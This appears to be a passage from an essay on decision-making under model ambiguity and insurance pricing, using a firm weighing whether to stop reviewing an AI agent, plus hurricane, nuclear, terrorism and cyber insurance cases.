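Hill gives the example of an urn holding a million red and blue balls. The governor is certain that at most 10,000 are red, and advisers estimate that at most ten are. A bet wins $10,000 if a ball drawn from the urn is blue and loses $1m if it is red. By the advisers' estimate, the bet's expected value is at least $9,989.90, so the governor takes it. If the stakes are 1,000 times larger, the governor relies only on the certain limit of 10,000 red balls. In the worst case, the bet has a 1% chance of losing $1bn and an expected value of −$100,000, so the governor declines.

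The firm in the worked case could use the Low and Middle models when a failure would cost less than $50m, and add the High model when it would cost more. Suppose the firm also has a minor agent whose failures cost $1m, and it would save $30,000 a year by no longer reviewing that agent. Each of the three models gives the same failure probability for both agents.

| | Minor agent | Main agent |
|---|---|---|
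| Cost of a severe failure | $1m | $100m |
| Yearly saving from stopping reviews | $30,000 | $3m |
| Models used | Low, Middle | Low, Middle, High |
| Worst expected loss | $10,000 | $10m |
| Reviews | Stop | Keep |

The smooth rule with *t* = 0.5 gives the same two decisions, with equivalent losses of about $14,000 and $5.54m. But it needs a curve and a weight for each model, while the confidence rule needs only an order of credibility and a policy on stakes. The two rules can also disagree. The governor might reasonably follow the advisers when little is at stake and ignore them completely whenever more than $10m is at stake. Hill proves that an ambiguity-averse person who uses the smooth rule cannot do this.

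Bradley (2024), in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, applies the confidence rule to natural disasters. He objects that most rules for ambiguity start from a set of models without explaining how large the set should be. To set the size, he says scientists should decide how the sets nest, since that depends on the evidence, and the insurer or regulator should decide how much confidence it needs, since that depends on its aims and values.

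Bradley also distinguishes the balance of evidence from its weight, which is how much evidence there is and how good it is. A forecaster who consults better weather data may end up with the same probability of rain as before, but has more reason to rely on it. If hurricanes and earthquakes have the same best estimate but much more evidence supports the hurricane estimate, an insurer needs a wider set of earthquake models to reach the same confidence, and should charge more for earthquake cover. The same applies to a new kind of AI agent, because even if its best estimate matches an older agent's, less evidence supports it.

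The flaw in the firm's $50m threshold is that it treats an agent that could cause a $51m loss much more strictly than one that could cause a $49m loss. Hill avoids such jumps by requiring the sets to grow continuously. The firm could do this by gradually raising the highest failure probability it considers from 1% to 10% as the possible loss increases.

Deciding what counts as one decision is harder. A firm with 100 minor agents could approve each of them using only Low and Middle, although a flaw they all share could cost $100m. The firm would have to add up the stakes of everything that might fail together. Measuring stakes by the worst possible outcome could make the firm too cautious, because almost any agent with internet access could conceivably do enormous damage. The firm would then always use the largest set, and the confidence rule would become the worst-case rule. Hill measures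 stakes by the worst outcome only to make the theory concrete, and allows for other measures.

Experts may also disagree about how to rank the models by credibility. One of the two readers of the 2026 incident reports would put a failure rate of 0.06% at the centre, and the other would put 4% there. The confidence rule cannot settle that dispute, but the dispute matters less at high stakes, because the set would include both rates.

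### When every listed model may be wrong

So far, the extra weight has moved among Low, Middle and High. But all three are simplifications, and perhaps none is right. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues call models with a real theory or evidence behind them "structured". They add "unstructured" models, which have no theory or evidence of their own and represent ways the structured ones might be slightly wrong. Their main rule is to plan for the worst model of either kind, after subtracting a penalty that grows with a model's distance from the nearest structured one.

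If relative entropy measures the distance, the earlier identity also works inside each model. A model with a probability *p*ₖ of a $100m failure gets an adjusted loss of

$$\lambda \ln\!\big(1 - p_k + p_k\,e^{100/\lambda}\big)$$

where λ is the penalty in millions of dollars per nat. A lower λ means less trust in the models. With λ at $100m per nat, the results are:

| Model | Stated probability | Shifted probability | Expected loss | Adjusted loss |
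|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% | 0.27% | $0.1m | $0.17m |
| Middle | 1% | 2.7% | $1m | $1.70m |
| High | 10% | 23% | $10m | $15.9m |

The main rule takes the worst adjusted loss, $15.9m, so it is more cautious than the ordinary worst-case rule. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues also describe a less cautious version, which applies the smooth rule to the adjusted losses. With *t* = 0.2, that gives $6.16m, and the firm keeps the reviews. With only one of the two precautions, the firm could stop them. Averaging the adjusted losses gives $2.20m, and applying the smooth rule to the unadjusted losses gives $2.70m. A regulator that asks for one allowance for wrong weights and another for wrong models should therefore check their combined effect.

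Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues interpret a 10% weight on High as the chance that High is the best approximation on the list, since it cannot be the chance that High is true if no listed model is right. Under this interpretation, the weights can still add up to 1.

The adjustment cannot account for a kind of failure that nobody listed, because relative entropy is infinite when an alternative gives some probability to an event that has zero probability under the original model. All the firm's models allow only two outcomes, no loss or a $100m loss. The adjustment can make the $100m loss more likely, but it cannot give any probability to a $1bn loss, however low λ is.

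*Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) studies decision makers who average the adjusted losses and distrust their models more when those models explain past events badly, and less when they explain them well. If one of the listed models is right, the distrust eventually fades and they simply average the losses. If none is right, the result depends on how they judge a poor fit. Those who excuse it too readily come to trust the model closest to the truth as though it were correct. Those who treat early misses as strong evidence against the models come to plan for the worst case. Those who apply a sound statistical test keep a moderate distrust, but may never settle on one action.

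Lanzani uses this last possibility to explain cycles in monetary policy. The models predict the results of a cautious policy well, so the central bank trusts them more and tries a bolder one. The models cannot explain the results of the bolder policy, so the bank becomes cautious again. A firm could go through the same cycle with its reviews. While the firm reviews the agent's work, the agent causes no severe failures and the models appear to fit, so the firm relaxes its reviews. If only a severe failure can make the firm distrust its models again, each cycle costs $100m. The firm would do better to test its models against the smaller errors that reviewers catch, although a model that predicts small errors well may still be wrong about large ones.

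## Working out the premium

An insurer that averaged the three models would expect to pay out $1.36m a year for each firm it covered. It could not safely charge only that, because a bad year might bring several $100m claims. It would need capital to pay them, and the investors who supplied it would want a return. Disagreement between the models affects how much capital the insurer needs, so it may raise the premium even if the insurer averages the models to find the expected loss.

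### The formula

Dietz and Walker (2016), in *Ambiguity and insurance*, start from a standard model in which an insurer maximises its expected profit but has to keep its chance of ruin below a set level. In a competitive market, the premium for a contract *c* is then

$$p_c = L_c + y\,(Z_{f'} - Z_f)$$

Here *L*꜀ is the expected loss, including administrative costs, and *y* is the cost of capital, meaning the yearly return that investors could earn elsewhere or that managers demand. *Z*_f is the capital the insurer needs for its existing policies, and *Z*_f′ is what it needs once it adds the new one. The capital load is the part of the premium that pays for the extra capital the new policy requires.

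The survival constraint determines the capital:

$$Z_f = \min\{x : P(\text{losses on } f > x) \le \varepsilon\}$$

The value at risk is the smallest sum that losses exceed with probability at most ε. *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, from the EU insurance supervisor EIOPA, gives the European rule. An insurer must hold enough to survive a year with 99.5% confidence, so ε is 0.5%, or 1 in 200.

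Suppose an insurer with a 10% cost of capital covered only the firm in the worked case. The average chance of a severe failure is 1.36%, which is above 0.5%, so the insurer would have to hold the full $100m. Holding it would cost $10m a year, and adding the expected loss of $1.36m would bring the premium to $11.36m. No firm would pay this to save $3m on reviews. The insurer can offer a reasonable price only if many firms share the same capital.

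### A hundred firms

Suppose the insurer covers 100 such firms and divides the cost of capital equally among them. The quickest method is to average the models first, give every firm a 1.36% chance of failure, and treat the failures as independent. The chance of more than four failures in a year is then 1.2%, and the chance of more than five is 0.25%. The insurer needs capital for five losses, or $5m a firm. Holding that capital costs $0.5m a firm, which brings the premium to $1.86m.

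This method is wrong because the failures are independent only within each model. If High is right, the insurer should expect ten failures and has a 94% chance of more than five. High has a weight of 10%, so an insurer with capital for five losses has about a 9.4% chance of ruin by its own weights. That is about 1 in 11, far above the 1-in-200 limit it thinks it has met.

The correct method keeps the models apart until the end. If *N* is the number of failures,

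$$P(N > k) = \sum_j w_j\,P(N > k \mid M_j)$$

Low and Middle almost never produce more than ten failures, so beyond that point only High matters. Since High has a weight of 10%, the insurer meets the 0.5% limit when the chance of losses exceeding the capital under High is at most 5%. Under High, the chance of more than 14 failures is 7.3%, and the chance of more than 15 is 4.0%. The insurer therefore needs capital for 15 losses, and the premium is $2.86m.

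A more cautious insurer might want to meet the 1-in-200 limit even if High is right. That takes capital for 18 losses. If the insurer still averages the models to find the expected loss, the premium is $3.16m.

All of this assumes that the firms' agents fail independently. Suppose instead that every agent runs on the same AI system, and a fault in that system would hit all 100 firms at once. Each firm still has a 1.36% chance of failure, but now there is a 1.36% chance that all 100 fail together. The insurer needs the full $10bn of capital, and each firm's premium is $11.36m. A firm insured alone would pay the same, so sharing capital has no benefit.

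| How the insurer sets its capital | Losses covered | Capital load per firm | Premium | $3m saving minus premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages first, assumes independence | 5 | $0.5m | $1.86m | +$1.14m |
| Keeps the models apart | 15 | $1.5m | $2.86m | +$0.14m |
| Meets the limit under High | 18 | $1.8m | $3.16m | −$0.16m |
| Allows for a fault shared by all firms | 100 | $10m | $11.36m | −$8.36m |

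A firm that had to buy insurance before stopping the reviews would stop them at either of the two lower prices. But except for the shared fault, the premiums are close enough to $3m that small details could change the decision. If the insurer can also use the premiums to pay claims, it needs less capital, and every premium in the table is divided by 1.1. The $3.16m premium becomes $2.87m, which the firm would pay. Administrative costs of $0.15m a firm would have the opposite effect, making the $2.86m policy not worth buying.

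The survival constraint is a quantile, so it does not depend on how bad the excluded outcomes are. Suppose the insurer cut High's weight from 10% to 1% and gave the difference to Low. The chance of the shared failure would fall to 0.47%, just inside the limit. The constraint would then require no capital for that failure, and the premium would drop from $11.36m to $0.47m. An insurer whose estimate is close to the limit should not use the constraint alone to set its capital.

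### Why disagreement acts like correlation

Under any one model, a failure at one firm doesn't change the chance of a failure at another. But a failure is evidence for High, so it raises the insurer's estimate for every other firm from 1.36% to 7.6%. The failures are therefore correlated from the insurer's point of view, even if the agents have nothing in common.

The correlation between any two firms is only about 0.06, but 100 firms make 4,950 pairs. The variance of the number of failures among *n* firms is

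$$\mathrm{Var}(N) = n\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p) + n(n-1)\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

where *p̄* is the average probability and Var(*p*) is the variance of the probability across the models. For 100 firms, the part due to chance is 1.3 and the part due to disagreement is 8.4. The standard deviation is 3.1 failures, compared with 1.2 if everyone agreed on 1.36%.

The variance due to chance grows in proportion to the number of firms, while the variance due to disagreement between models grows roughly with the square of that number. Selling more policies therefore lowers the premium much less than it would for an ordinary risk. With 10,000 firms, an insurer that assumes independence would charge about $1.53m, and one that keeps the models separate would charge about $2.41m. The second insurer's price will not fall below about $2.36m however many firms it covers, because it always needs capital for a world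 in which a tenth of its customers fail.

The ambiguity load is the extra premium that customers pay because the probability is in dispute. At a premium of $3.16m, the load is $1.30m. An insurer with no dislike of ambiguity would still charge $1.00m of this if it had a survival constraint and calculated correctly. Only the remaining $0.30m comes from a decision to be more cautious about High than its weight requires.

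Evidence can reduce the load much more than a change of attitude can. If new tests ruled out High and left Low and Middle in their old proportions, the insurer would need capital for only four losses. The expected loss would be $0.4m, and each firm's annual premium would fall from $2.86m to $0.8m. That saving of about $2m per firm each year could pay for a lot of testing by the insurer and its customers.

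### Putting a price on the insurer's caution

Dietz and Walker apply a version of the alpha-maxmin rule to the chance of ruin. The expected loss stays an average over the models, but the capital becomes

$$Z_f = \min\Big\{x : \alpha \max_{\pi} P^{\pi}(\text{losses} > x) + (1-\alpha)\min_{\pi} P^{\pi}(\text{losses} > x) \le \varepsilon\Big\}$$

where π ranges over the models. In the portfolio of 100 firms, an alpha of 0.1 requires capital for 15 losses. This matches the averaging insurer because High also has a weight of 0.1 there, and the other models hardly matter at that level. An alpha of 0.3 requires 17 losses, and anything from 0.5 to 1 requires 18. Negotiating over alpha within this range would move the premium by at most $0.3m.

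To separate the loads, Dietz and Walker also work out prices for some simple kinds of disagreement. Suppose the models agree on how widely losses vary around their average but disagree about the average itself, which could be anywhere in a range with equal probability. The premium then has three parts: the expected loss, a risk load that would exist without any disagreement, and an ambiguity load. Their expression for the last part simplifies to

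$$\frac{y}{1+y}\,(2\alpha-1)\,h$$

where *h* is half the width of the range. If the expected loss on a contract could be anywhere from $1m to $9m, *h* is $4m. With a cost of capital of 10%, the load is zero at an alpha of 0.5 and about $0.36m at an alpha of 1. Here the $5m in the middle of the range affects the premium far more than the insurer's attitude does.

Under Dietz and Walker's assumptions, this load cannot grow with the ambiguity of the insurer's existing policies, although they describe it as doing so. They assume that a model which predicts higher losses on the new contract also predicts higher losses on the existing policies. The two ranges therefore add up, and the fraction that would make the load depend on the existing policies always equals one. Existing policies would matter if the models ranked them differently from the new contract, because the new contract could then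 be a hedge, like splitting work between two agents. Dietz and Walker recognise this possibility but leave it out to keep the mathematics manageable.

If the models are symmetrical around a central one, a more ambiguous set of policies provably needs more capital when alpha is above 0.5. Low, Middle and High aren't symmetrical, because High is much further from Middle than Low is, so an alpha of 0.5 isn't a neutral attitude for lists like this one.

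### Two ways to blend

When insurers of natural disasters combine conflicting models, they call it blending. *Catastrophe Model Blending* (Calder, Couper and Lo, 2013) compares two methods. Frequency blending is ordinary model averaging, applied to the chance of exceeding each size of loss. Severity blending averages the models' losses at a given probability. If one model puts the 1-in-100-year loss at 200 and the other at 300, severity blending puts it at 250.

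The two methods rarely agree. In the portfolio of 100 firms, frequency blending of the total losses is the same as keeping the models apart, so it requires capital for 15 losses. Severity blending takes the 1-in-200 result under each model, which is one loss under Low, four under Middle and 18 under High. The weighted average is 3.6 losses, which gives a premium of $1.72m. That is even less than the insurer charged when it wrongly assumed independence. A fourth loss would ruin the insurer, and the chance of four or more is about 10% under its own weights.

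Calder and colleagues defend severity blending by arguing that if two equally good models give answers of 100 and 200, the truth probably lies between them, so 150 is unlikely to be very far wrong. Blending is a sensible way to choose a single best guess, but a survival constraint is about the cases in which the best guess is far too low.

They prefer frequency blending for an insurer that has to add up its exposure across many policies. It keeps a list of simulated events, so the insurer can see which policies a single storm would hit and how much its own reinsurers would pay. It also makes the capital reflect the disagreement between the models. To get this benefit with AI agents, an insurer has to pick one model at random for each simulated year and apply it to every firm. If it blends the probabilities for each policy and then simulates the policies separately, it gets five losses and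 $1.86m again.

### Hurricanes in Florida and Dominica

Dietz and Niehörster (2020), in *Pricing ambiguity in catastrophe risk insurance*, tried these methods on real hurricane models. Their larger case covers wind damage to about 5 million homes in Florida. They had 15 models of how often hurricanes form, some based on climate physics and others on statistics, and fed each into the same damage model. Their smaller case covers 3,000 low-income homes on the Caribbean island of Dominica. It uses one hurricane model and six models of how well the buildings would withstand hurricanes. In both cases they gave the models equal weight and assumed a 1-in-200 ruin limit and a 10% cost of capital.

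| | Florida | Dominica |
|---|---|---|
| Premium under each model alone | $8.8bn to $16.3bn | $0.47m to $1.4m |
| Expected loss, averaged over the models | $3.8bn | $0.18m |
| Premium with alpha at 0.5 | $11.3bn | $0.93m |
| Premium with alpha at 1 | $13.6bn | $1.33m |
| Premium with severity blending | about $10.5bn | about $0.86m |
| Premium with frequency blending | about $9.8bn | about $0.72m |

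In Florida, $7.5bn of the $11.3bn premium pays for capital, so customers pay three times the expected loss. Dietz and Niehörster treat each group of homes as the insurer's only business, which makes the capital load higher than it would be for an insurer that also covered other risks. Raising alpha to 1 adds 20% to the premium in Florida and 43% in Dominica. Even then, the Florida premium stays below the $16.3bn that the most pessimistic model would give on its own, because the insurer still averages the expected loss across the models.

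Both kinds of blending give lower premiums than an alpha of 0.5 does. The premium from the Florida frequency blend is lower than the premiums from 12 of the 15 models taken alone, and corresponds to an alpha of roughly 0.2. Dietz and Niehörster conclude that insurers who blend may be showing little aversion to ambiguity, or even a preference for it.

That conclusion seems too strong. Each list has one model that is far more pessimistic than the others, and an alpha of 0.5 gives it half the weight on capital. When they removed that model from the Florida list, the severity blend gave a premium of $10.11bn, slightly above the $10.07bn for an alpha of 0.5, though the frequency blend was still lower, at $9.3bn. An insurer that averages because it has no reason to favour any model isn't seeking ambiguity just because it gives one outlier less than half the weight.

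There is also some doubt about what alpha measures here. Dietz and Niehörster print Dietz and Walker's formula, which averages probabilities of ruin, but they describe the calculation as averaging the highest and lowest estimates of the 1-in-200 loss. Their Dominica results fit only the second method. They report that the worst model would need a weight above 69% for frequency blending to match an alpha of 0.5, whereas under the printed formula 50% would always be enough. For the 100 firms, with an alpha of 0.5, averaging the probabilities requires capital for 18 losses and a premium of $3.16m, while averaging the losses requires capital for 9.5 losses and a premium of $2.31m. A regulator that told insurers to use an alpha of 0.5 would have to specify which average it meant.

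Frequency blending gave the lowest premiums for hurricanes, but for the agents it gave a much higher premium than severity blending. The difference comes from how precise each model's forecast is. In Florida, the most pessimistic model has a weight of 1/15, so by itself it would use up the 0.5% limit only at its 1-in-13-year loss, which for hurricanes is far smaller than a 1-in-200-year loss. For the 100 firms, High would use up the limit at its 1-in-20-year loss of 15 failures, which is close to its 1-in-200-year loss of 18. Combining many independent firms makes High's forecast precise, so even a small weight on it raises the capital almost to High's own level.

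Dietz and Niehörster also found that leaving out any one of the Florida models made little difference to the alpha-based premium, unless that model was one of the two extremes. An insurer would still need the other models, because the average of the two extremes greatly overstated the expected loss. Dietz and Niehörster generally see a rough extra multiplier on the premium as a poor substitute for an explicit ambiguity load, but they would accept one for losses worse than any listed model allows.

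### What a competitive market would charge

The calculations so far take one insurer's capital as given and leave out how buyers respond to the price. *Robust Insurance Pricing and Liquidity Management* (Pang, 2025) models a whole market in which insurers compete, build up reserves in good years and raise money from investors in bad ones. The insurers distrust their model of losses, so they use robust control with a relative-entropy penalty. In the paper's main numerical example, this distrust raises the price of insurance by 4.2% to 5.6%.

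In the portfolio of 100 firms, disagreement between the models raised the premium from $1.86m to $2.86m, or 54%. Several of Pang's assumptions help explain the gap. All the risks in the market are perfectly correlated from the start, so distrust of the model can't add correlation, which accounted for most of the ambiguity load for the agents. Losses also arrive as a smooth stream of small shocks, not as rare claims of $100m. The insurers have no 1-in-200 limit to meet and can always raise more money, at a cost of 20%. The penalty also keeps the alternatives they worry about fairly close to the original model, whereas High's failure rate is ten times Middle's.

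Buyers also limit the price. With Pang's figures, they would stop buying insurance once the premium reached about 16% above the expected loss. Nobody in that market would pay three times the expected loss, as buyers do in Florida, and a 5% increase is already about a third of the most that insurers could add. The 4% to 6% is therefore a poor guide to what an insurer should add for AI agents, because their failures are rare and large, and estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 100.

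Pang's results on reserves are more useful for a new kind of risk. Insurers that distrust their model seek new capital before theirs runs out, and they build up about 50% more before paying dividends. The price of cover also depends on how much capital the industry has. After heavy losses, capital is scarce and cover becomes expensive, even if nobody has changed their mind about the probabilities.

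Distrust of the model need not make insurance more expensive when insurers can also invest in risky assets. *Robust Investment-Driven Insurance Pricing and Liquidity Management* (Chen, Dhaene and colleagues, 2026) adds these investments to Pang's model. If the investments tend to do well when claims are high, they work as a hedge, and competition leads insurers to pass the benefit on to customers. When the industry has plenty of capital, the premium can even fall below the expected loss. Chen and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that insurers who lose money on their policies have mispriced them. Insurance for AI agents is unlikely to get this discount, because a fault serious enough to hit many firms at once would probably also lower the share prices of companies that make and use AI. An insurer that owned those shares would lose money on its investments just as the claims came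 in.

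## How insurers priced risks they had never seen

Two kinds of evidence bear on what insurers charge when probabilities are in dispute. Researchers have asked professionals to price hypothetical risks, varying how much experts agreed about them. Insurers have also faced real risks with little or no history, from nuclear accidents to pandemics. Those cases involved real money, but many factors changed at once.

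### What professionals said they would charge

For *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (1992), Hogarth and Kunreuther sent a questionnaire to 1,165 actuaries, who calculate insurers' prices, and received 469 usable replies. The actuaries had to price a one-year warranty on a computer part that cost $100 to repair. In some versions, experts agreed that the part had a 0.1%, 1% or 10% chance of failing. In others, they disagreed and the same figure was only a best estimate. Failures were either independent or caused by a single manufacturing flaw that would affect every computer or none.

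When experts disagreed, actuaries charged about 50% more if failures were independent and about 67% more if they came from a shared flaw. The second increase is more revealing because averaging the experts' estimates would not produce it. With a shared flaw, failures are already perfectly correlated, so an insurer that averaged would charge the same whether the experts all said 1% or disagreed but averaged 1%. With independent failures, disagreement acts like correlation, so even an insurer that averages its models needs more capital.

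The actuaries may have had a reason other than caution for adding to the price. An insurer that wins business by quoting the lowest price has probably underestimated the risk, which economists call the winner's curse. The more the experts disagree, the larger this error is likely to be, so an insurer that averages their estimates might still add something to its price to allow for it. Nobody was bidding against the actuaries in this scenario, but they may have made the allowance out of habit.

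*Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) gives median prices from the same survey. For 100,000 computers with a 1% chance of a shared flaw, disagreement raised the price per computer from $1.22 to about $11. The actuaries charged as if the chance were 11%, which is roughly the gap between Middle and High in the worked case. Only 14 to 22 actuaries priced each version, so the exact multiple is unreliable, but the effect was clearly weaker for common failures, with the price only doubling at a 10% chance.

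Kunreuther and colleagues also surveyed underwriters, who decide whether to sell cover and on what terms, and reinsurers, who insure other insurers. Underwriters at 43 companies returned 171 questionnaires. One scenario was a 1% chance that an underground tank of toxic chemicals would leak and cost $1m, an expected loss of $10,000. The average premium was $17,500 when experts agreed on the probability and $27,000 when they disagreed. It rose to $32,300 when the size of the loss was uncertain too.

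| Who set the price | Risk | Price when experts disagreed, relative to when they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Actuaries | Independent computer failures | 1.5 times |
| Actuaries | Flaw shared by all the computers | 1.7 times |
| Underwriters | Earthquake | 1.2 times |
| Underwriters | Leaking tank | 1.5 times |
| Reinsurers | Earthquake | 1.3 times |
| Reinsurers | Defective product | 1.7 times |

### Conflict and imprecision

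These questionnaires described ambiguity as a mix of disagreement and general uncertainty, so they can't show whether professionals treat experts who disagree differently from experts who give imprecise estimates. Cabantous (2007), in *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*, separated the two in a survey of 78 French actuaries. The actuaries charged more under either kind of ambiguity than for a known probability, and they charged the most when experts disagreed.

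Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, repeated the comparison with 80 people who worked for US insurers, most of them actuaries. The participants had to insure 1,000 homes against a flood, hurricane or fire, with a $100,000 claim for each home damaged. Two modelling firms either agreed on a yearly probability of 1%, agreed on a range of 0.5% to 2%, or disagreed, with one estimating 0.5% and the other 2%. The average premium, a geometric mean used to limit the effect of extreme answers, was $1,281 when the firms agreed on 1%, 25% higher when they agreed on the range, and 30% higher when they disagreed.

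Cabantous and colleagues conclude that insurers dislike ambiguity, but most of this increase could come from averaging. The 1% is the geometric mean of 0.5% and 2%, whereas their arithmetic mean is 1.25%. An insurer that weighted the two firms' estimates equally would therefore charge 25% more even if it didn't dislike ambiguity. The researchers tried to correct for this by subtracting the expected loss from each premium, but they subtracted $1,125 instead of $1,250, which is 1.25% of $100,000.

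With the right figure, the ordinary mean premium was nearly the same in all three cases: 1.63 times the expected loss when the firms agreed, 1.69 times for the range and 1.66 times for the conflict. The medians differ more, at 1.0, 1.2 and 1.54 times, so many of the insurers may have disliked ambiguity, especially conflict. But the survey is much weaker evidence of this than its headline figures suggest.

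It also gives little support to the French finding about conflict. Across all three hazards, premiums were 4.5% higher for conflict than for imprecision, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Premiums for conflict were higher for floods and hurricanes, but not significantly, and 8% lower for fires, which was just significant. Insurers also expected different levels of agreement for different hazards. When the two firms gave exactly the same chance of a fire, only 15% of respondents found anything unusual in the estimates, compared with 52% for a hurricane. For a new kind of AI agent, as for hurricanes, an underwriter might reasonably be more suspicious of perfect agreement than of disagreement.

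### Rules of thumb

In the 1992 survey, 70 actuaries explained on the form how they set their prices. Of these, 20 charged exactly the expected loss, and 30 calculated the expected loss but charged more without saying why. Another 15 multiplied the expected loss by a factor for the risk, and 5 added a share of the standard deviation. One actuary charged exactly the expected loss when experts agreed and 25% more when they disagreed, labelling the extra a "conf factor", probably short for confidence. Another divided the expected loss by 0.7 when the probability of a loss was 1% and by 0.8 when it was 65%.

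In the worked case, these rules would turn the average expected loss of $1.36m into a premium of between $1.70m and $1.94m. An insurer that kept its models separate would charge $2.86m to cover 100 such firms, so the rules of thumb set too low a premium even though they seem cautious. But Kunreuther and colleagues warn that the actuary, the underwriter and the reinsurer may each add a load without knowing that the others have too. Three loads of 25% would bring the premium to $2.66m. This is close to the $2.86m needed only by luck, because the same loads would give the same premium if all the firms' agents shared one fault, when the insurer would need $11.36m.

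The surveys have other weaknesses. Only 9% of the reinsurers replied, and their average answer for an unnamed danger with an agreed probability implied a price below the expected loss. The ratios between prices are therefore more believable than the prices themselves. Several actuaries complained that the scenarios didn't say how much the insurer could afford to lose, an amount that a survival constraint depends on.

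The survey respondents also couldn't lose customers by charging too much. Hogarth and Kunreuther thought ambiguity would matter less in markets where people trade repeatedly and quickly learn from the results. In one laboratory market, where volunteers traded insurance by auction, prices came close to the expected loss and ambiguity made no difference. Insurance against rare disasters gives much slower feedback than an auction, so insurers have less chance to learn not to charge extra for ambiguity.

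### Nuclear power

In the early years of commercial nuclear power in the United States, most utilities refused to build reactors because they could not get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, partly a response to this, required reactor operators to carry insurance, clarified who would be liable for an accident, and committed the government to covering losses above the insured amount. Insurers shared the risk through a pool, American Nuclear Insurers.

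Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers this a success for insurers, though Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has some interest in the conclusion. The pool inspects each reactor and charges more for those it rates poorly, and its ratings correlate with the regulator's own reports. In 1981, researchers worked backwards from the premiums and found that insurers were charging as though a reactor would have a serious accident once in 400 years of operation. The government's latest estimate was once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual incidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

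The insurers may have foreseen less than their premiums suggest. The 1981 calculation came two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, which may have influenced the premiums. Premiums also have to pay for capital. If the premiums were three times the expected loss, as in the hurricane calculations for Florida, the insurers expected an accident only about once in 1,200 years. They would still have been far more pessimistic than the government.

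The insurers were also cautious about how much they would cover. Adjusted for inflation, the pool's maximum payment has not risen substantially since 1957, although its members now keep more of the risk instead of passing it to reinsurers. The insurers priced the smaller losses but refused to cover the largest ones, much as a worst-case planner would, before they had seen a serious accident.

### Hurricanes

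Hurricane Andrew hit south Florida in August 1992, and a number of insurers and reinsurers failed. Dietz and Niehörster attribute the failures mainly to prices and reserves based on losses from the previous two decades. Those decades were unusually quiet, with an average of 1.5 intense Atlantic hurricanes a year from 1971 to 1991, compared with 2.2 a year from 1944 to 1991. The value of insured property was also changing, so past losses were a poor guide even to the cost of an ordinary storm.

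The two hurricane averages imply a rate of about 2.7 intense hurricanes a year before 1971. An insurer that gave equal weight to the earlier and recent rates would have expected 2.1 a year, 40% more than the recent record suggested. One that planned for the worst case would have expected 2.7, or 80% more. The insurers that failed instead relied on a single model, which assumed that the future would resemble the past 20 years, even though older records supported a different one.

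Partly because of Hurricane Andrew, insurers began to use computer models of hurricanes, but their estimates differed widely. In 2014 the three leading modelling companies' estimates of a 1-in-250-year loss in Florida ranged from $54bn to $151bn. Many insurers now use several models, but they blend the estimates instead of planning for the highest one.

### Terrorism

Before 11 September 2001, US insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra cost. They continued to do so even after earlier attacks caused losses of hundreds of millions of dollars. The September attacks cost insurers $32.5bn, more than any previous event. Insurers quickly began to exclude terrorism or charge far more for it. At O'Hare Airport in Chicago, the premium for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold, according to Trout.

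A very large increase can be consistent with averaging, even if it looks like an overreaction. However strong the new evidence, an average can't exceed the highest probability on the list. If the whole 275-fold rise came from changed beliefs, the list must have included a model whose probability was at least 275 times the old average. An insurer that averaged must have initially given such models a combined weight of at most 1/275, or about 0.4%, because a larger weight would have made the old average higher.

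In the worked case, one severe failure raises the average less than sixfold, because the High model already had a weight of 10%. An insurer that raises its price 275-fold has either come to believe a model it had almost completely ignored or raised the price for some other reason. Insurers had previously charged nothing for the risk, which suggests that neglect was at least part of the explanation.

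### What a government backstop does to the price

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 required US insurers to offer terrorism cover, and in return the federal government agreed to pay most of the losses above a deductible. Kunreuther and colleagues had earlier discussed a similar way to divide losses from earthquakes and leaking tanks. The customer would pay the first part, a pool of insurers the next part, and the government anything above a high limit, such as $10bn for an earthquake.

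The effect on price can be large. Suppose one insurer covers 100 firms like the one in the worked case, and the government pays for every severe failure after the fifth in a year. The insurer then needs capital for five losses instead of 15, which costs $0.5m a firm. Its expected loss falls to about $0.86m a firm because it no longer pays for the extra failures in the worst years. The premium therefore falls from $2.86m to about $1.36m.

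The government's expected cost is about $0.50m a firm, or $50m a year in total. If it charged the firms for this, each would pay $1.86m. The remaining saving of $1m comes from assuming that the government can borrow after a disaster instead of holding expensive capital beforehand.

If the government charged nothing for the backstop, nearly all of its subsidy would go to cases in which High is right. Without the backstop, an insurer that wanted to survive even if High was right would charge $3.16m, and the firms would keep their reviews. With a free backstop, it would charge $1.36m, and the firms would stop their reviews. If High then turned out to be right, taxpayers would pay about $500m a year. Trout supports backstops but warns that badly designed ones encourage this kind of carelessness.

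A backstop can also make private prices hard to interpret. US states set up funds to help owners of underground tanks meet their legal duty to pay for leaks. Kunreuther and colleagues cite an estimate that the funds charged a tenth of what commercial insurers would for similar risks. The insurers may have been too cautious or the states too generous, and the prices alone don't show which.

### Cyberattacks

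Cyber insurance at first seems to be an exception to the idea that insurers ignore new risks. In 2017, the WannaCry attack caused about $60m in insured losses and NotPetya caused about $3bn. Yet US cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims that year, a smaller share than in earlier years, and their premiums stayed stable until 2019. Trout concludes that these insurers had successfully allowed for major attacks.

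Some of the largest claims for cyberattacks were made under other kinds of insurance. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4bn for the NotPetya cyberattack under its property insurance, and its insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied. The two sides settled in 2024. Insurers call this kind of exposure "silent cyber" because the policy doesn't clearly cover or exclude cyberattacks. Cyber insurers could therefore make healthy profits while other insurers paid for the same attack without having priced the risk.

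Cyber insurers suffered losses in 2020 and 2021, when claims rose sharply, and they raised premiums in response. Trout attributes the losses mainly to the pandemic, because criminals took advantage of public anxiety and of companies that had moved to remote work without securing it. On this account, the insurers understood cyberattacks but had not modelled how a pandemic would affect them. Premiums and the share of premiums paid out in claims later returned to their earlier levels. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike cost insurers between $0.4bn and $1.5bn, but premiums did not rise much afterwards.

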